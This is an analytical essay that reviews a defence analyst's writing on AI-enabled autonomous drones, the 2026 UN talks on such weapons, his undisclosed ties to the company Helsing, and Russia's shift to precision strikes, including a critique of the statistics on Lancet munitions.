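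Even so, they do well on the RUSI tests. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with drone manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones and 70 to 80 per cent for those with autonomous navigation. One or two autonomous drones could often do the work of eight or nine manually flown ones, and soldiers could learn to operate them in a day or less. Some interviewees had drones to sell, but Ukrainian units adopted the technology quickly, which suggests the benefit was real. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025. In the spring of 2026, longer-range drones with the same kind of guidance began to hit Russian supply convoys.

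In their RUSI analysis, the three doubted that an advanced army would gain much from autonomy, but they were comparing it with artillery and missiles. For Ukrainian drone units, the more important comparison was with remotely piloted drones, which the Russians could jam. The three noted that autonomy protects a drone from jamming, but this protection mattered more in practice than their overall assessment implies.

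Later reports support their doubts about cameras. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still relied on operators to identify targets. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets, including tanks, that human pilots could see. A developer added that good thermal cameras were expensive, and Russia had used paint and tyres on its parked aircraft to confuse image recognition. According to a German supplier to Ukraine, however, the software is improving, including in loitering munitions from ZALA, the Lancet's designer.

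New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, published on 10 June 2026, described a test said to have taken place two years earlier. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without an operator choosing the targets. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If the claim is true, the test took place only months after RUSI published the paper.

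On the Russian side, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that autonomously guided drones struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 and that some Russian designs can select targets without an operator, but this does not prove that the drones in that strike did so. "Autonomous" can also describe drones that fly pre-programmed routes to targets somebody chose before launch. In September 2026 Janes reported a Russian security source's claim that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia flew this way. A few fully autonomous attacks have probably happened, but the evidence does not show that they are routine. This fits what the RUSI authors expected, which was that armed forces would mostly use autonomy to support people.

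### The UN talks of 2026

The three were also right to expect little from the CCW. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to discuss a possible accord for two more years, but no commitment to binding rules. Before the meeting, Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

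In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the draft text changed on the final night. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

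This outcome supports the forecast more than the remedy. Regulating particular uses was supposed to be more realistic than a ban, yet after Russia objected, even a general reference to restrictions was dropped. Disagreement over definitions also seems less decisive than the three suggested, since most members were ready to negotiate without an agreed definition. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty must now look outside the CCW. They could then go ahead without Russia and the United States, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

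### Helsing

By the time the paper appeared, Cranny-Evans was working for Helsing, a defence AI company. The paper's author note gives his role as thought leadership and government affairs. Thought leadership usually means writing and speaking to influence how people see a company's field, and government affairs means dealing with officials and politicians for the company. Both involve persuading people, some of whom might also read a RUSI paper on autonomous weapons.

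This matters because a company that sells AI to armed forces has a commercial interest in the rules on autonomous weapons. It could lose business under a complete ban, and might gain some if governments bought more defences against such weapons. The paper contains arguments against the ban and for the defences. That does not make the arguments wrong, and O'Neill and Ashbridge, whose notes mention no such employer, made them too. The three also often find that an army would do better with the weapons it already has, which would do little to help a company sell new ones. Even so, RUSI's page for the launch event described Cranny-Evans as a former analyst and an Associate Fellow without mentioning Helsing, so people who read only that page would not have known of his interest.

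It is unclear how far his job at Helsing overlapped with the research. His RUSI post ended in December 2022, about halfway through the literature review, so he did at least the early work as a member of the institute's staff. Neither the author note nor his RUSI profile gives the date he joined Helsing, which could have been during the review or at any time after it up to publication. The policy chapter mentions the UN and ICRC appeal of October 2023, so the three were still revising the text after April of that year. He may therefore have been working for Helsing when they finalised their argument against a ban.

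His departure is just as hard to date. His RUSI profile, which lists a report from October 2024, still says that he "now works at Helsing", but that sentence is identical to the one in the February author note and may be out of date. The date matters for his later journalism because Calibre Defence, the news outlet he went on to found, has covered Helsing.

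## Calibre Defence and Russian precision strike, 2024–2026

Calibre Defence is a British news outlet and consultancy covering the arms industry and modern warfare. Cranny-Evans owns and edits it, and was writing for it by December 2024. He says on its "About" page that he wanted to publish "balanced analysis combined with technical insights" in articles that are detailed but easy to understand. He also sells advertising packages and consulting based on his own knowledge and a network of other researchers.

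The companies Calibre writes about are therefore also possible customers. It puts paid articles in a labelled category, *Sponsored editorials*, which listed nine in March 2026, including one on ground robots made by Milrem. Its *Interviews* section consists largely of conversations with company executives. Cranny-Evans does not name his consulting clients on the "About" page, so readers of an ordinary article cannot tell whether it concerns one of them. His biography there mentions Janes and RUSI but not Helsing. A newer version of his RUSI profile, which names him as Calibre's owner, also omits Helsing.

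That profile also mentions a book, *Target Stopped: The History of the Modern Tank*, which Osprey Publishing released on 22 September 2026. According to the publisher, Cranny-Evans argues that the tank is essentially the same idea as at the start of the Second World War, an armoured vehicle that takes a large gun where it is needed and supports infantry, though the technology inside has changed far more. He covers the period since 1945 era by era and explains each development by the threat that drove it. His 2020 essay stressed what active protection systems could not yet stop, whereas one chapter of the book is called "Active protection becomes essential".

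### Helsing's HX-2

Helsing launched the HX-2, a 12 kg loitering munition with a range of 100 km, in London on 2 December 2024. Calibre Defence published Cranny-Evans's article *HX-2* three days later. Much of the article reports what the company and the British defence secretary said, but he ends by asking who should operate such a weapon in the armies that might buy it.

A loitering munition attacks targets in the tactical battle, much as an anti-tank missile does. But its crew launches it from behind the front line, and its range also makes it useful to higher commanders. Cranny-Evans thought loitering munitions would therefore require a new type of unit. A large drone such as Turkey's Akinci is easier to fit into an existing force, which can run it like an aircraft. He argued that a loitering munition is fully useful only as part of a joint force, in which the different services work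 together. He expected this to be hard for Britain, where the army can fly almost none of its drones in the country's own airspace. The argument is sound, and Russian practice supports it, since Lancet crews usually work with a separate reconnaissance drone.

Calibre Defence published a second article, *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, in July 2025. Waldemar Geiger wrote it for the German outlet Hartpunkt, and Calibre republished it with some additions. The additions suggest that the British Army might give the HX-2 to its artillery or its infantry.

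Neither article discloses that Calibre's editor had worked for Helsing. The omission matters more in the first, because he wrote it himself and RUSI had listed him as a Helsing employee only ten months earlier. He also suggested that the HX-2 might avoid the Lancet's problem of too small a warhead, a favourable guess about a product he had not seen in combat. Nothing suggests that Helsing influenced the article, but readers needed to know of the connection to judge it.

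Drawing on a company presentation, Geiger describes three uses of AI in the drone. The first is navigation, in which a downward-facing camera compares hundreds of terrain features with a stored map so the drone can find its position when satellite signals are jammed. The second is terminal guidance, which does not need the data link. The third is automatic target recognition, which detects and classifies objects. Helsing said it could technically let the software decide to attack as well, but left that decision to a person for ethical reasons.

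If the link fails after the operator has approved a target, the drone can still carry out the decision. If it fails earlier, the operator cannot approve a target, and Geiger does not report what the drone does then. The human role therefore depends on how Helsing and its customers set the software for that case.

### Where the shells come from

Helsing presented the HX-2 as Europe's answer to the Lancet, which Russia had come to rely on partly because it was short of shells. Cranny-Evans had contributed to *Ore to Ordnance*, a study by Borovikov, Hutyk and colleagues that traced Russian guns and ammunition from raw materials such as iron ore and cotton to the front. RUSI and the Open Source Centre, a research group that works from public data, published it in October 2024. He is one of 15 listed authors, and the list does not show who did which part.

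The team combined trade records, leaked financial documents and Russian railway data to work out which companies supplied which. Borovikov and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of Russia's computer-controlled machine tools came from China and that Russia imported 55 per cent of its chromium. Its imports of nitrocellulose, a propellant ingredient, had risen 70 per cent since 2022. Western sanctions had concentrated on goods such as microchips, whose supply is hard to disrupt. The team advised governments to focus on artillery and stop key materials before they reached Russia.

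They did not expect any single loss to be enough. Losing the whole Plastmass ammunition plant might deprive Russia of 300,000 rounds, equal to about a seventh of the 2.1 million new 152 mm and 122 mm shells it was expected to make in 2024. Russia could also buy finished shells, and cutting off nitrocellulose to Russian factories would not affect that supply. WiredGov's *Brothers in Arms* (2025), a reprint of a commentary Cranny-Evans wrote for RUSI, puts North Korea's deliveries at up to 5.8 million rounds, potentially 40 per cent of Russia's ammunition.

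### Counter-battery fire and the Lancet

In January 2025 CHACR, the British Army's think tank, published the briefing *A Russia revolution*, on how Russia was fighting Ukraine's artillery. A footnote in the 2026 RUSI paper confirms that Cranny-Evans wrote it. He explains that in 2022 Russian units typically answered a single Ukrainian gun with fire from a whole battery or a full salvo of rockets. This became wasteful once the Ukrainians spread out their howitzers and coordinated their fire from separate positions, and Russian commanders had fewer shells to fire.

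Russian forces turned to guided weapons for almost all of their strikes on Ukrainian guns. A drone usually finds the gun by its muzzle flash or heat, and a radar may switch on briefly to refine the position. An artillery command post then appears to choose the weapon. A Lancet goes first if one is available, because it can follow a gun that starts to move, and a Krasnopol shell may come next.

The figures come from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that collects videos of strikes. It had recorded 898 uses of the Lancet by 6 January 2024 and 2,722 by 4 January 2025, an average of five a day over that year. The briefing lists 1,300 strikes on howitzers and rocket launchers. LostArmour judged that 329 of these destroyed the target and 679 damaged it, while the other 292 missed or had an unknown result.

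The briefing is unclear about whether the 1,300 strikes on artillery took place over the whole period or only in 2024. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans later date them to 2024. Artillery was a main target in either case, accounting for about 70 per cent of the strikes recorded in 2024 if the figure covers only that year, or just under half of all recorded strikes if it covers the whole period.

Cranny-Evans warns that such data are affected by the biases of the people who collect them. A Russian unit has little reason to publish a miss, so the success rate is probably too high. The total could be too low, because LostArmour cannot count a strike that nobody released on video. The damage ratings are also uncertain. A Ukrainian officer had told Cranny-Evans that his own gun kept appearing online as destroyed when it still worked. The growth in recorded strikes is better evidence than the tally of wrecked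 guns, but it later slowed. In July 2025 Calibre gave a total of more than 3,400 strikes, or about 110 a month since January, compared with about 150 a month in 2024.

### From mass to mass precision

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans extended the argument to the whole Russian strike system in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, which RUSI published in August 2026. They worked on it from October 2025 to June 2026, interviewing four specialists on the Russian armed forces and two serving Ukrainians. They also used public strike data and many articles from Russian military journals. The Russia Strategic Initiative of US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, funded the work. That command has an obvious interest in the Russian threat, but the paper does not read as an attempt to inflate the threat, since much of the text is about Russian failures.

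The two argue that Russia moved from mass firepower to mass precision because heavy unguided fire became harder to sustain. Western rocket launchers forced the Russians to disperse their ammunition, which slowed their rate of fire. Ukrainian guns were often more accurate and sometimes had a longer range, so Russian guns stayed far back. From there the Krasnopol, with a range of 25 km, could not reach its targets, but early Lancets could fly 40 km. A Z-16 drone found the target, relayed the Lancet's signal and observed the strike, so that another could be ordered if the first failed.

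By 2024 Russian crews often shelled a Ukrainian position to keep the gunners down, then sent Lancets one after another until one hit. When Russia attacked towards Kharkiv that May, LostArmour recorded 302 Lancet strikes, 108 of them in the Kharkiv region, many against vehicles and howitzers arriving as reinforcements. Russia also dropped more than 40,000 glide bombs during 2024. These have wings and satellite guidance, and aircraft can release them 40 to 70 km from the target.

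Precision did not replace mass, as Kaushal and Cranny-Evans say. It is unclear how far it reduced the shelling, because the figures conflict. They report that Russia was firing 45,000 rounds of all types a day in the summer of 2024, while *Ore to Ordnance*, which Cranny-Evans also worked on, gives 7,000 to 16,000 a day for the period after the peak of June 2022. Part of the gap may come from whether the count includes mortars and rockets. If the lower range is right, Russia had given up much of its massed fire, whereas 45,000 rounds a day would mean that massed fire had returned in the same months that Lancet use peaked.

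#### The Lancet statistics

The two also tested whether Lancets reduced shelling. They compared Lancet strikes recorded by LostArmour with shelling events recorded by ACLED, a project that collects data on armed conflict, over about 130 weeks in three sectors. The correlation coefficients were −0.31 in Donbas, −0.29 in Kharkiv and −0.28 in Zaporizhzhia, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Weeks with more Lancet strikes therefore tended to have slightly less shelling. Squaring the coefficients suggests that the two series shared roughly 8 to 10 per cent of their variation.

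They write that the P-values, all below 0.002, rule out chance. That claim is too confident, because the usual calculation treats every week as independent, but one week of a war is much like the next. Two series can also move in opposite directions over several years without either affecting the other. For example, Lancet production could have grown while shell stocks fell for unrelated reasons.

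In their second test, they checked whether shelling fell in the weeks after Lancet use rose, allowing for differences between sectors and months. They designed the model themselves but used an AI tool to write the code.

| Weeks after Lancet use | Estimated effect on shelling | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.112 | −0.552 to 0.329 |
| 2 | −0.155 | −0.469 to 0.160 |
| 3 | −0.280 | −0.636 to 0.075 |

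The third-week estimate means that 10 per cent more Lancet strikes were associated with roughly 3 per cent fewer shelling events three weeks later. But all three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans concede that the result is "technically below statistical significance", though they find it notable that the effect grows over time. The growth is smaller than the standard error of either the first or the third estimate, so it may be noise. They also take the test as a sign that the Lancet strikes came before the reduction in shelling, but they report no test of the reverse order, which they would need to support that.

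The numbers could mean that Lancets let Russia fire fewer shells, but they fit equally well with units using Lancets because they had no shells. ACLED records events rather than rounds fired, so even a firm result would not measure how much ammunition Russia saved. The two authors point out that Russia still worked hard to obtain more shells, and they warn against assuming that cheap precise weapons will free its artillery from the need for heavy supply.

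Ukrainian gunners' accounts are better evidence of what the Lancet did. Crews built shelters covered with layers of netting and kept each gun in a "cold" hide between missions, moving it to a "hot" one to fire. Some left the gun after firing in case a Lancet came. These precautions reduce a crew's fire even when the Lancet misses.

#### Terminal guidance

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans date the use of automated terminal guidance on the Lancet to about the end of 2023, but they do not examine how well it worked. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode that winter. In a video from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Lancet's success in 2024 is poor evidence that the software worked well, since much of that success depended on operators and reconnaissance drones.

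Cranny-Evans's Calibre article of 2 July 2026, listed by the news aggregator Feedbagel, describes Russia's Molniya strike drones as "now fully autonomous" in its headline. Its opening sentence refers only to "some evidence" that they are becoming so. The evidence is stronger for another Russian drone, the V2U. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us had no communication parts for an operator to use, but did have a computer able to run recognition software.

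#### The Rubicon Centre

The paper's main example of the new methods is the Rubicon Centre, a Russian drone unit that develops its own tactics with some independence from the defence ministry. Its crews strike up to 40 km behind the front at whatever lets Ukraine see and control the battlefield. Based on LostArmour's data, their most important targets appear to be drones and their operators, small radars, electronic warfare and communications equipment, and supply routes.

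These attacks reinforce one another. Russian drones can fly more freely near the front when Ukrainian jammers have to move back, and they are harder to detect when Ukraine loses a radar. Rubicon's operators also search for the signals of powerful drone antennas, which probably helps them find hidden Ukrainian crews. According to one report, Rubicon destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. This may be an extreme case, but it shows why Ukraine worries about Rubicon.

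Kaushal and Cranny-Evans expect Rubicon's way of working to outlast its current drones. They describe small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, as effective but inefficient. One source found that only 43 per cent of missions hit their target, while jamming stopped about 31 per cent and another 10 per cent ended with a warhead that failed to explode. They contrast these results with the 99 per cent reliability expected of an American shell. The comparison is unfair because a shell can work perfectly and still miss. The shell's 1 per cent failure rate should instead be compared with the 10 per cent of drone missions in which the warhead did not explode.

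### Missiles followed by drones

Russia's long-range strikes changed in a similar way. In the first month of the invasion, Russia fired about 150 cruise missiles, often five to nine at an airbase, whereas the United States had fired 59 at one Syrian airbase in 2017. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think Russia wanted to put the bases out of action for a short war and did not allow for Ukraine dispersing its aircraft. Between April and July 2022, Russia fired roughly 2,000 missiles of all types at a wide range of targets, but seldom struck the same target again soon enough to stop repairs.

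General Sergey Surovikin took command in late 2022, and the campaign became more focused. The power grid came to make up 50 to 70 per cent of targets, depending on the season. Iran's cheap Shahed drone, which Russia later built as the Geran, let Russian planners attack small targets such as substations and keep cruise missiles for large power plants.

The usual pattern became a missile strike followed by drones. The authors count an average of 3.6 drone strikes after each missile strike in the same area in 2024, and seven in 2026. They suggest that the drones may prevent repairs by hitting targets the missiles have already damaged. They also offer the simpler explanation that aircraft can launch missiles promptly, while drone crews need time to set up. The rise may also just mean that Russia had more drones. The authors would need to match individual targets, not just areas, to show that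 the drones were following up the missile attacks.

They found no clear sign that Russia had become faster at planning these attacks. Gaps of four to eight days still separated the waves, but each wave lasted longer.

### Limits in a war with NATO

The paper prompted a Forces News report, *Ukraine 'can't concentrate' forces due to Russia's precision warfare, expert says*. The expert, Michael Clarke, said that Ukraine could only punch small holes in the Russian lines and send armour through for a limited time. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe the same problem on the Russian side. Russia can increasingly suppress Ukrainian troops without huge barrages, but it lacks the skilled, mobile units to exploit the gaps, and Ukrainian drones attack any forces that advance. Russian theorists propose moving fast units through corridors cleared by precision strikes, but Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find no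 evidence that the Russian army has agreed on a solution.

They also do not assume that Russia would fight NATO as it fights Ukraine. They expect it to build more cruise and ballistic missiles, and to make the Geran faster and more expensive until it resembles a cheap cruise missile. In Ukraine, Russia believes that time is on its side, so it can wear down air defences with drones of which only 8 to 10 per cent get through. Russian planners expect a war with NATO to be decided early. Russia would face massed air attack, nuclear weapons would play a larger part, and it would need a few missiles that are very likely to hit.

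Much of this forecast rests on Russian military journals, whose contributors sometimes have a stake in what they recommend. Officers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, for instance, favour hypersonic missiles that would give their service a bigger role. The paper acknowledges this rivalry between services and treats the journals as a guide to Russian thinking, not as a plan. It expresses more confidence that Russia will keep what it has learned about organisation, above all the value of a single command and of striking the same target repeatedly. If that is right, NATO cannot judge the threat by counting Lancets and Gerans, because the planners and drone crews who learned to use them could apply the same methods with better weapons.
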